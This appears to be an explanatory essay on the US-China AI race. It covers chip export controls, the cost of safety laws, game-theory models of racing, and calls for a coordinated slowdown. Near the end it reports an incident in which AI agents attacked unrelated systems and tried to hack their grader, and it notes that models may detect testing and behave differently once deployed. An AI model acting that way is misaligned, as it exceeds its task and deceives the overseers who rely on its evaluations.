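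These figures show an investment boom. A new data centre adds to GDP while it is being built, before it produces anything. The imported chips inside it do not count towards GDP, so it adds less than it costs. Productivity is a better measure of whether AI is making the country richer in a lasting way. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) put output per hour in businesses outside farming at 2.1% above its level a year earlier. That growth is respectable, but it is at the low end of the range for the past two years. If AI were already making workers across the economy much more productive, the rate should be rising.

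The AI boom might be the first stage of a long rise in living standards. Whalley notes that companies need time to learn how to use a general-purpose technology and to develop the other inventions that make it worthwhile. But the boom might also end with a lot of debt and too many data centres. The Bank of England warned that high share prices depend on AI delivering the profits investors expect.

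The gains so far are not going mainly to employees. *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (International Business Times, 2026) reports that pay and benefits came to 49.6% of national income in the third quarter. That puts 2026 on track to be the first year below half since records began in 1929. Workers can still earn more when their share falls. If national income grew by 4% while their share fell from 50% to 49.6%, their total pay would rise by about 3% before inflation. AI may not be the cause of the fall, since one year's figures cannot separate its effect from those of interest rates, weak unions or high profits in other industries. But the fall is a reason to doubt that growth in national income will reach most people without further policy.

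We also can't tell from the figures how much of the boom is due to rivalry with China, so an official who credits the race for 4.3% growth is guessing. American AI companies invest partly because they expect profits and fear one another, and they would have done much of this without a Chinese competitor. To measure the effect of rivalry, an economist would need something like Kantor and Whalley's CIA files to identify the investments that happened because of China.

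### What else the money could have done

An investment can make a profit and still leave a country poorer than if the money had gone to something with a higher return. Civilian government research offers a rough standard of comparison for public money. Fieldhouse and Mertens estimate that it has returned 140–210% in the United States since the Second World War, far more than roads or other infrastructure. In a later paper, *The Social Returns to Public R&D* (2025), they warn that cutting civilian research to reduce the deficit could damage growth more than past cuts, which fell largely on defence research.

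Taking money from medicine or physics to fund an AI race would therefore be risky. It would make economic sense only if the AI spending achieved something that companies would not have done by themselves. Some spending could do this, such as funding universities to study how to use AI in schools or hospitals and publish what they learn. That looks more like the research that has brought good economic returns in the past. Paying a company to build next year's model a few months sooner looks more like Apollo, and the mission itself would have to justify the expense.

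Private investment is harder to judge, because the government does not choose where most of it goes and nobody knows what investors would have bought instead. They might have put the money into factories, housing or shares in some other fashionable industry. But data centres also use scarce resources. A crew of electricians that spends a year wiring one cannot spend that year on a factory, and growth figures include only what the crew built, not what it would have built otherwise.

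## Does the policy add to the lead? Chip controls and safety rules

A government that accepts the downsides of staying ahead still has to choose policies that extend its lead. In the United States, the debate over which policies do so is mostly about selling AI chips to China and safety rules for American developers. On the available estimates, chip policy could change the American lead by many months. The safety laws that legislators debated in 2025 would change it by days, but the speed limits that Amodei proposed in November 2026 could shorten it by weeks or months.

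### How the chip controls work

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, decides which goods companies need a licence to export. Its rules also cover many products that foreign factories make with American technology, including the chips that Nvidia designs and a Taiwanese company manufactures. In October 2022 it began requiring licences to sell China advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. BIS says it aims to restrict China's ability to buy advanced chips or to manufacture those "critical for military advantage".

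The first rules set limits partly by how fast a chip exchanges data with other chips, so Nvidia made versions with slower links for China. In October 2023 BIS switched to performance density, roughly the computing power per unit of chip area. It also extended the licence requirement to 43 countries to stop resellers, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*. In December 2024 BIS restricted high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that every advanced AI chip needs. CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls* cites an estimate that this memory accounts for about half the production cost of an Nvidia AI chip.

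Policy then changed direction several times. In its last days, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for exports of advanced chips worldwide. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. That spring, the government also stopped Nvidia from selling China the H20, a weaker chip designed to comply with earlier rules, but it reversed the decision in July. In January 2026, it opened the way for sales of more powerful chips to China, with conditions and tariffs. Willkie Farr & Gallagher's *BIS Paves the Way for Chip Exports to China* (2026) interprets this as an attempt to keep American superiority in compute while letting companies expand their Chinese business.

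Meanwhile, Chinese companies had found they could rent the chips they were not allowed to buy. The 2023 rules barred exports to other countries "for an entity" based in China, but did not specify whether that covered renting out computing time. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand soon ranked among the top importers of AI chips.

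On 16 November 2026 BIS moved to close this route. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any foreign data centre that gives Chinese companies access to more than a small amount of computing power. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million points on BIS's scale of processing performance. That equals about 760 Nvidia H100 chips. The rule also requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of smuggling.

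The rule may not survive a legal challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS used to advise companies that its regulations did not cover computing as a service, and that it lobbied Congress for a law that would let it regulate such services. It also notes a split within the government, where the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule but Commerce has to enforce it.

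### Did the controls widen the gap?

Chinese AI companies are short of compute. *China’s AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips*, a Wall Street Journal report in Hindustan Times, says that DeepSeek limited its chatbot in mid-November to free up chips for training. Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers after it released Kimi K3 in July. Engineers at both companies and at Alibaba said that research had repeatedly slowed over the past year, partly because of these shortages. *Jensen Huang is back*, in The Straits Times, reports that after the November rule, Tencent's president told investors that reduced access "sets everyone back in China".

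Export controls are not the only possible cause of a chip shortage in China, because Chinese companies also have less money than American ones. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* compares Alibaba's plan to invest $53 billion over three years with the $650 billion that four American companies planned to spend in 2026 alone. Isolating the effect of the controls requires an estimate of how many chips China would have without them.

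The Institute for Progress estimated how much more compute the United States would add than China in 2026, according to the blogger Scott Alexander in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*. The United States would add 31 times as much if nobody smuggled chips, 10 times as much with smuggling at its usual rate, and about twice as much if the US government allowed sales of Nvidia's better chips. On these figures, the controls account for most of the gap in new compute. But the last figure assumes that Chinese companies would get the chips, which the Chinese government has not always allowed. Although the US government licensed some sales of the H200, the Chinese government held up about 600,000 of the chips in Hong Kong, according to The Straits Times.

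*Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, from the China and technology newsletter ChinaTalk, estimates how much the November rule adds to the lead. It calculates that rented chips supply about a fifth of China's AI compute, and a third of the compute in clusters suitable for training frontier models. By the end of 2028, each tenth of this rented compute that the rule stops would delay China by a little over a month in reaching a given level of frontier compute. The six-month delay in the title would therefore require stopping roughly half of the rented compute.

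The result depends heavily on enforcement. The rule exempts chips that companies use only for commercial recommender systems, such as the software that selects the next video a user sees. The operator of the two largest data centres in question gets 69% of its revenue from one customer with a short-video platform, probably ByteDance. BIS would have to find out whether such a customer was using the chips to rank videos or to train a language model.

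So far a wider gap in compute has not produced a wider gap in models, partly because companies copy each other. *Why America Wins*, by the forecasters at AI Futures Project, argues that all the big companies stay within about a year of each other because they learn from one another's models and papers and hire one another's researchers. The controls may still have helped, since Chinese laboratories might have caught up completely if they had had more chips. But if a policy adds a year to the lead in compute, we shouldn't assume it also adds a year to the lead in models.

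### Substitutes, smuggling and efficiency

Critics say the controls are building up a competitor. Haishi Li, an economist at Hong Kong University, told Pak (2026) that the restrictions slow Chinese AI companies but give Chinese chipmakers the whole home market (*U.S. moves to prevent China from remotely accessing advanced semi-conductor chips*). DeepSeek is reportedly training its next flagship model, V5, on Huawei's chips. If that works, it will be the best evidence yet that Chinese laboratories can build frontier models without Nvidia's chips.

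Anthropic replies in *2028* that Beijing was investing heavily in chipmaking years before the controls, through programmes such as Made in China 2025. That is true, but private companies such as Alibaba and Tencent had less reason to help while they could buy better chips from Nvidia. The controls gave them a commercial reason to support the domestic chip industry the state already wanted.

How fast the substitutes can arrive matters more. Huawei planned to make about 750,000 of its latest chip in 2026, far fewer than customers wanted. SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, is running at 98% of capacity, and some customers have to wait more than a year. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* expects high-bandwidth memory to limit Huawei's output. *2028* cites an analysis of company plans in which Huawei produces 4% as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. That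 percentage could fall even if Huawei's output grows, because Nvidia's could grow faster. The comparison leaves out other Chinese chipmakers, but also Google's and Amazon's chips.

Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, projects how many times more compute the United States would have than Chinese firms in 2030. In the loose scenario, Chinese companies rent compute from American cloud providers. In the tight scenario, the government ends these rentals, stops chip smuggling and withdraws the H200 licences.

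| | Chinese chip production grows slowly | Chinese chip production grows fast |
|---|---|---|
| Loose controls | 5 times | 3 times |
| Tight controls | 17 times | 5 times |

Tight controls leave the United States further ahead in both columns. But if tight controls cause Chinese production to grow fast, and it would have grown slowly under loose ones, the American advantage in 2030 would be fivefold either way. The controls would still have helped in the meantime, since Rhodium Group expects them to raise the advantage in 2027 from sixfold to twelvefold. Their value therefore depends on whether the next two or three years matter more than the following ten.

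Smuggling also reduces the effect of the controls. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up in China. In one case, federal prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers. BIS had about $50 million a year to enforce the controls when Alexander wrote in 2025, so a larger budget might be one of the cheapest ways to widen the lead.

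The evidence is weakest for the claim that a shortage of chips made Chinese laboratories more inventive. DeepSeek's cheap and capable models made the idea popular in early 2025, but Amodei told ChinaTalk at the time that DeepSeek's success made export controls even more important. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* cites Anson Ho of Epoch AI, who sees little reason to expect laboratories with fewer chips to discover better methods faster. Alexander notes that people who say scarcity helps China never recommend it for American companies.

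The controls also strain relations with China. The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions* reports that China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures the day after the November rule came out, with a tariff truce due to expire in January.

### Anthropic against Nvidia

Anthropic and Nvidia both say they want America to win, but they recommend opposite policies. Chhabra (2025), Anthropic's witness at a Senate hearing, called access to chips and chipmaking tools the "single most significant, controllable factor" that could let China catch up. *2028* cites a study in which tighter restrictions would leave the United States with about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. Nvidia's Jensen Huang argues that the restrictions only push China to become self-sufficient, and that America is better off if China keeps depending on American technology.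 David Sacks has defended chip sales on similar grounds.

Anthropic and Huang disagree largely because they have different races in mind. Anthropic ranks having the most capable models above adoption at home and sales abroad, and expects AI to speed up AI research soon. If that is right, the compute each side has in the next two years matters most, and lost chip sales matter little by comparison. Huang sees self-improving AI as one more step in the technology's normal development. If progress stays gradual for decades, it could matter more whose chips and software the world gets used to, and giving up a market as large as China's could be a serious loss.

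Huang's argument works only if China agrees to stay dependent on American chips, but Beijing has told companies to use domestic chips and has delayed American ones. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) concludes that selling chips does not appear to be changing China's drive to make its own. The argument is stronger for countries such as Brazil or Malaysia, which have no comparable policy of replacing American chips.

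American companies could lose customers elsewhere by selling more chips to China. In Anthropic's pessimistic scenario, Chinese companies use American chips to meet much of their demand at home, which frees Huawei's chips for export to poorer countries. While chips are scarce, selling them to China also leaves fewer for American laboratories.

Anthropic's case is weak on timing. The large American advantage in compute has not yet produced a lead close to the 12 to 24 months that the company forecasts for 2028 if Washington acts. If self-improving AI takes until the late 2030s, the controls may have helped China build a chip industry before the period that Anthropic considers decisive. Nvidia and Anthropic also both have money at stake, since Nvidia wants customers and Anthropic competes with Chinese models. However, Anthropic has given up some sales for its position by refusing to serve majority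 Chinese-owned companies.

Sacks also opposes AI safety regulation, and Alexander finds it inconsistent to worry about small regulatory costs while supporting chip sales. The two views fit together if the race is for customers, because chip sales win them and regulation might drive some away. They are much harder to reconcile with Sacks's statement that "every month counts", which implies a race for the best model. In that race, selling chips to China could shorten the lead by far more months than the safety laws under discussion when Alexander wrote would.

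### What safety rules cost

Alexander looked at California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a proposal for a federal law. All three focus on similar duties for the largest developers, who would have to publish the rules their models follow and a safety policy, protect whistleblowers, test whether their models could help someone cause mass casualties, and tell the government if the answer was yes.

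Alexander estimated that METR and Apollo Research, two non-profits that run safety tests, spend about $5 million and $15 million a year, and he allowed $25 million for a large company to do the same work. He thought training OpenAI's GPT-6 would cost between $25 billion and $75 billion, so testing would add at most 0.1%. People at AI companies told him that complexity, staff and delay would cost more than the tests, and suggested a total of 1% of training costs. He added another 1% for what campaigners might ask for next, such as outside audits and chips that report their location. At the time, he put the American advantage in compute at 10 times. Raising training costs by 2% would reduce it to about 9.8 times.

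If the compute available for frontier training grows by a factor *g* each year, a compute advantage of a factor *f* gives a lead of 12 × ln *f* / ln *g* months. With fourfold annual growth, a 2% advantage gives a lead of about five days, and a tenfold advantage about twenty months.

Fourfold growth is a round assumption. A more recent estimate from the Institute for Progress converts compute into time by equating 16 times as much compute with a 13-month lead. Each month of lead is then worth 24% more compute, which corresponds to a *g* of about 13. That figure measures how much compute a month of progress in models has been worth, not how fast anyone adds chips.

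| Value of *g* | Cost of 2% | Value of a tenfold advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6.6 days | 25 months |
| 4 | 5.2 days | 20 months |
| 5 | 4.5 days | 17 months |
| 13 (from the Institute for Progress estimate) | 2.8 days | 11 months |

Alexander's conclusion does not depend on the growth rate, because faster growth shrinks both figures by the same proportion. A tenfold advantage is worth about 116 times as much time as a 2% one. A loss of three to five days is small even compared with the measured lead in models, which is about six and a half months.

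The estimate has other weaknesses. The 1% figure came from conversations, and nobody has checked it against a company's accounts. Alexander also left out laws on how schools, hospitals and businesses use AI, such as Colorado's, which he thinks could slow adoption. He even doubts that safety rules shrink the lead, since SB 53 makes companies report how they protect model weights, and chips that report their location would be harder to smuggle. Reporting on security does not make weights secure, so the benefit from SB 53 depends on what companies do.

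### Delays that more chips cannot shorten

The biggest omission is delay. If a law makes a company wait six weeks for an outside test, the company loses six weeks however many chips it owns. With fourfold annual growth, a six-week delay is equivalent to a 17% rise in training costs. Alexander's sources included delay in their 1% figure, but they were considering the modest laws of 2025.

Proposals have since become more demanding. In September 2026, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) argued that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger, and that America need not lose its lead through coordinated pacing. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published in November, proposed principles for a law that would limit how fast AI may improve itself. A developer might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build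 more advanced ones, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

Anthropic already applies a 14-day version to itself. It has also postponed the start of pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account, reports that Amodei called this delay "very substantial" because American frontier laboratories are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones.

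Losing the full 60 to 90 days would use up 30% to 45% of a lead of six and a half months, and the wait would apply again to each new model that advanced the frontier. The real loss would probably be smaller, because developers could keep using their older models during the wait and would lose only the extra speed the newest one gives them. That extra speed is modest today, but it would become large if AI took over most AI research, which is when Amodei most wants a limit.

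The effect also depends on what a rule delays. ChinaTalk distinguishes limits on the compute or automated research that companies may use from rules that delay the release of finished models. It expects the limits to remove a good part of the American lead, but not all of it. Delaying releases might barely reduce the lead. If Chinese laboratories gain about six months by learning from American models, and American releases come six months later, the Chinese laboratories lose about six months of new models to learn from. This reasoning depends on uncertain estimates of how much China copies, and it fails if spies steal the unreleased models.

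Amodei wants to combine slower development with tighter chip controls. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, lists three bills that Amodei supports for this purpose. One of them, the MATCH Act, would press allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment. ChinaTalk estimates that a November rule cutting off half of China's rented compute would set back its frontier compute by about six months by the end of 2028. That is about as long as two 90-day waiting periods, so it could offset them if Chinese models were delayed by the same amount, but copying makes that unlikely.

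## What racing costs, and whether rivals can slow down together

A 90-day waiting period would not shrink the United States' lead if Chinese laboratories waited 90 days too. People who want both countries to slow down argue that racing makes both less safe, whoever wins. Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, helps show when rivals would choose caution and when they would race even though both would rather not.

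### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (2013), a report by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, gives an early model in which *n* teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. The larger μ is, the more the outcome of the race depends on capability and the less a team can gain by cutting corners.

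A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team succeeds, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 a team does not care who succeeds, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, the point at which no team could do better by changing only its own level of safety.

Suppose no team knows how capable it or any rival is. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by about ε/μ, where μ measures how much skill matters. Beating a rival is worth *se*, because the AI works with probability *s* and the team then gets 1 instead of 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. But with *n* teams, the team would have won anyway in 1/*n* of cases, and in those it has added ε to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when *s* = μ/(*en*).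 Safety therefore falls with more teams or more enmity, and rises when skill matters more. If μ is at least *en*, every team chooses complete safety.

The result changes if everyone's capabilities are public. The most capable team always wins, and only its lead over the second team, Δ, determines how careful it can be. It chooses *s* = Δ/*e*, up to complete safety. If it were any more careful, the second team would gain by dropping enough precautions to overtake it. In a third version, each team knows only its own capability, and weaker teams take fewer precautions.

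With μ = 2, the formulas give these risks of disaster:

| What teams know | 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 5 teams, *e* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 0% | 20% | 60% |
| Only their own | 19% | 33% | 44% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 23% | 42% | 45% | 67% |

Surprisingly, information makes the race in the model more dangerous. A team that learns it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, gains a reason to gamble. Extra teams usually add to the danger too, but they can reduce it when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal. With μ = 5 and *e* = 0.5, the risk falls from 3% with two teams to about 1% with five, because only weak teams gamble and a weak team is unlikely to beat four others.

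The model is useful for the direction of these effects, but its percentages mean little. It assumes that the race has a single finish line and that the winner takes everything, and both assumptions are in doubt for AI. It also assumes that no competitor holds false beliefs about another. When the US Air Force overestimated Soviet missile production in 1957, better information would have eased fears. Tests that show how many months China is behind could therefore make a race safer or more dangerous, depending on what governments would have believed without them.

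### Two states, with numbers

The role of enmity is easier to see in a smaller version of the model with two states. The payoffs are the same, but each state can only be careful or fast. In this illustration, which uses invented numbers, the risk of disaster is 5% if both are careful, 30% if only one is fast, and 40% if both are. A fast state always beats a careful one, and two states that make the same choice are equally likely to win.

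If both are careful, each state can expect 0.95 × (1 − *e*/2), since it wins half the time. If only one is fast, that state gets 0.70 and the other gets 0.70 × (1 − *e*). If both are fast, each gets 0.60 × (1 − *e*/2). The table gives the payoff to one state:

| Enmity | Both careful | It is fast, rival careful | It is careful, rival fast | Both fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *e* = 0.2 | 0.86 | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.54 |
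| *e* = 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| *e* = 0.8 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.14 | 0.36 |

At *e* = 0.2, caution is best whatever the rival does. Even a state that expects to lose would rather see its rival succeed than add to the risk of disaster.

At an enmity level of *e* = 0.5, each state does best by matching the other, so mutual caution and a race are both stable. Which one happens depends on what each side believes about the other. A state should be careful only if it is at least 89% sure that its rival will be. At *e* = 0.4, it would need to be only 50% sure, so a small rise in enmity greatly increases the trust that caution requires.

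At *e* = 0.8, each state does better by going fast whatever the other does. Both end up with 0.36, although each would have had 0.57 if both had been careful. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Good intentions and reassurances can't solve it, because a state that fully trusted its rival to be careful would still gain by going fast.

With these risks, the game changes when enmity, *e*, reaches 0.25 and again at about 0.53. Enmity depends partly on belief, so political language can push a country past either threshold. When Trump says that whoever wins AI wins, he implies that coming second is worth very little. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that recalls the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". In the model, someone who means that slogan has an *e* above 1 and prefers a disaster to the rival's victory.

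One country's rhetoric can be enough to start a race. Suppose enmity rises to 0.8 in Washington and stays at 0.5 in Beijing. Washington then goes fast whatever Beijing does, and Beijing does best to go fast too, because its expected payoff is 0.45 if it does and 0.35 if it stays careful. The risk of disaster rises from 5% to 40%, even though China's view of an American victory has not changed. If Beijing's enmity were only 0.2, Beijing would stay careful and the risk would be 30%.

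High enmity can also be justified. If a rival's victory really would bring permanent tyranny, a leader who says so isn't exaggerating the stakes. The example doesn't establish how bad a Chinese or American victory would be, but it does show that people who put *e* close to 1 should give some evidence for it, because so much depends on that number.

Beliefs about the danger of speed matter as much. If a state thinks that going fast alone carries a 10% risk of disaster instead of 30%, it will race ahead of a careful rival whenever *e* is above about 0.1. CNA's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* notes that Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity. A leader who dismisses the danger would want to race even against a country he did not much mind losing to.

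### Three ways a race can go wrong

The example combines every disaster into one number, but Rendall and colleagues separate three dangers: the United States could lose the race, the race could lead to war, and people could lose control of the AI they are racing to build.

One argument against racing is that at most one country can win, and it may not be the United States. The large American advantage in compute makes defeat look unlikely for now. But China has not yet concentrated its chips on frontier models, and a declared race might persuade it to.

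The danger of war comes mostly from uncertainty. Governments can count planes and missiles, but they cannot count AI the same way, and tests of its abilities are often wrong, so each side could believe it would win a war. A country might also enter a crisis without knowing that its rival had already broken into its networks. AI speeds up warfare and leaves leaders less time to think. This might tempt a weaker state to let machines decide when to launch nuclear weapons, as the Soviet Union's "dead hand" system was designed to do.

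A state could also attack to stop a rival from pulling ahead. Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to doubt this, including that leaders tend to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction and that the two leading countries both have nuclear weapons. It is hard to imagine either country bombing the other's data centres over what looks like harmless research. Rendall and colleagues think the danger would be much greater if one side's AI were visibly going through an intelligence explosion. Taiwan adds to the danger because it makes a large share of the world's advanced chips and the two countries already disagree about its status.

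Loss of control is the danger that earlier arms races did not have. Developers train AI by rewarding its behavior, which does not tell them what goal it has learned. It may behave well in training but differently in use, and frontier models can often tell when someone is testing them. Rendall and colleagues use a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which 40% saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043.

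Racing makes this danger worse because it leaves less time to solve the problem, moves money and researchers away from safety, and encourages secrecy that keeps outsiders from checking the work. The least cautious developer may also decide the outcome for everyone. If nine out of ten laboratories decide that a system isn't safe to build, the tenth can still build it.

Unlike losing the race, losing control of AI would hurt both sides, so even bitter rivals have a reason to cooperate on preventing it.

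### The security dilemma and race talk

AI can easily create a security dilemma because the same model can often be used to defend and to attack. A system that finds flaws in software lets its owner repair them at home or exploit them abroad, and a rival cannot tell which the owner intends. For example, in a November 2026 interview quoted in *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called Chinese models dangerous and said that the best defence was for American laboratories "to continue at the frontier". A Chinese official could make the same argument about American models, and if both governments acted on it, each would see the other's defence as a new threat.

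Ó hÉigeartaigh warns that describing AI development as a race could make it one. This would be a security dilemma started by rhetoric. If China responds to American talk of dominance by investing more in AI, Americans can cite the investment as proof that they were right. Rendall and colleagues share this worry, and compare the technology companies that promote the race story to earlier lobbies that exaggerated foreign threats because they stood to gain from competition.

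Events in 2026 give this claim mixed support. Chinese companies have begun to talk more openly about self-improving AI, but they have commercial reasons to copy American companies. Beijing's drive to make its own chips is partly a reaction to export controls, which would have had that effect even if American officials had never mentioned a race. After Trump refused in September to slow down, China responded publicly by continuing to ask for safety talks. A government's words probably matter most when they confirm what the other side already suspects from its actions.

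### Does a lead buy time for caution?

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who supports racing, responds to these objections in a passage quoted by Rendall and colleagues. He writes that a healthy lead gives the United States "room to maneuver", because it could "cash in" part of the lead to make its AI safe. A country only a week ahead would lose its lead if it spent an extra month on testing. Aschenbrenner also expects a strong lead to help Washington set up an international safety regime on favorable terms.

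Armstrong and colleagues' model supports the first part of this. When capabilities are public, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by enmity, so doubling the lead doubles safety, up to the maximum. But doubling both lead and enmity leaves safety unchanged. If a government widens its lead with measures that make its rival hostile, or persuades its own voters that second place would be unbearable, it may end up no safer than before.

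Rendall and colleagues object to other parts of the plan. It assumes that China would not attack before the United States reached superintelligence, and that the United States could then either intimidate the Chinese government into accepting American rules or overthrow it without intolerable losses. It also assumes that American leaders would use their lead to work on safety.

Trump's behaviour bears on that last assumption, because in September he gave the American lead as a reason to keep going. If a government treats every lead as something to protect, a larger lead will not make it more careful. But Amodei writes that the White House has since issued an Accord on Super Intelligence that advocates placing outside evaluators in AI companies. The administration has therefore accepted some of the checks that caution requires but rejected a slower pace.

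A national lead of six months is of little use to an American company whose closest competitor is also American. That company's own lead may be a few weeks, so it could use the national lead to slow down only if the other American companies agreed to slow down at the same time.

### The call to slow down

In September 2026, Amodei made a proposal meant to bring about that agreement. He gives two reasons for the timing. He says AI has been advancing much faster since the summer, mainly because it increasingly helps build its successors. He was also alarmed by an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. A swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program grading them. The damage was small, but he worries that a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months.

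He thinks that calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense, because nobody could have learned much about today's dangers from models that weak. Current models, by contrast, give researchers plenty to study. His answer has three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. They would check training as well as finished models, and report incidents.
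2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

In the model's terms, the second step would make several American teams behave more like one. Amodei says some of this coordination is legally difficult and would need the government's support. Competition law generally stops rivals from agreeing to hold back their products.

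The other chief executives supported Amodei to different extents. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the industry should pace frontier development and promised to let in outside evaluators. Elon Musk of xAI replied "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither man endorsed the whole plan. Musk later added that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could keep new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding them would not address Amodei's main worry, because a company can use an unreleased model to build the next one.

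Some critics distrusted the call for a slowdown because of who was making it. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but notes that Anthropic was winning that competition and preparing to sell shares to the public. He asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself at all. A slowdown tends to favour whoever is ahead when it starts, but that would not explain why Altman and Musk supported one, since their companies had reason to want to catch up.

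Trump's refusal the next day removed the government support that the second step needs. By November, Amodei was pursuing the same goal through legislation. He also stated his objections more clearly, calling stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" and saying that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

### Why Beijing objected

Amodei wants to talk to China about safety while keeping it behind in AI. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that, alongside a slowdown, he supports restrictions on chips and chipmaking equipment, better protection against model theft, and action against unauthorised distillation. Amodei later described this as "holding the line on export controls".

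China's state-run newspaper Global Times saw this as the real purpose of the proposal. According to the newsletter writer Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, it accused Amodei of trying to hold back Chinese AI with "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies" and to shut China out of governing the technology. A state newspaper would probably have criticised any American plan that kept the chip controls, but the objection also makes sense given China's interests.

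The two-state example shows why. Suppose that chip controls raise the American chance of winning a careful race from 50% to 90%. At *e* = 0.5, China's payoff from mutual caution falls from 0.71 to 0.52, while it could still get 0.70 by going fast and winning. China would now do better by breaking an agreement that was barely worth keeping when the odds were equal.

Supporters of the controls would say that this leaves out their main effect, which is to make racing futile. If China could not win even by abandoning all caution, it would have little reason to break an agreement. With the same numbers, China would do better to race only if racing gave it at least about an even chance of winning. The controls could therefore help a slowdown if they were tight enough to rule out a win. If they leak, they might give China both a grievance and a realistic chance of catching up by cutting corners.

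Amodei's two aims are compatible, since rivals have often negotiated while competing. But China would be agreeing to slow down while the United States kept extending its lead, and Amodei has said little about what China would get in return beyond a lower risk of disaster. Whether that is enough depends on how seriously Chinese leaders take the risk.

### What Trump and Xi agreed

Presidents Trump and Xi met three times in 2026 before December, in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. In its *Fact Sheet* (2026) on "Historic Deals with China", the White House presented the first meeting mainly as a set of trade deals. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, the May and September meetings together led to an agreement to improve communication about AI risks.

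Trump set low expectations for the September meeting. He said superintelligence would be a big topic, but "I want to leave it exactly where it is", and added that this was China's position too, according to Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents*. Xi instead spoke of a responsibility to keep AI under human control.

In Washington, the United States and China agreed to a new dialogue in which officials would exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round by November. They also agreed to a communication channel for contacting each other about AI incidents. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the American announcement, and Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, confirmed both points in *Urgent* (2026). The White House said the two governments had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but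 Xinhua continued to call it AI.

Before the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said he also expected the two sides to share good methods for testing advanced models before release. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he described the dialogue as a way to guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstandings. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert.

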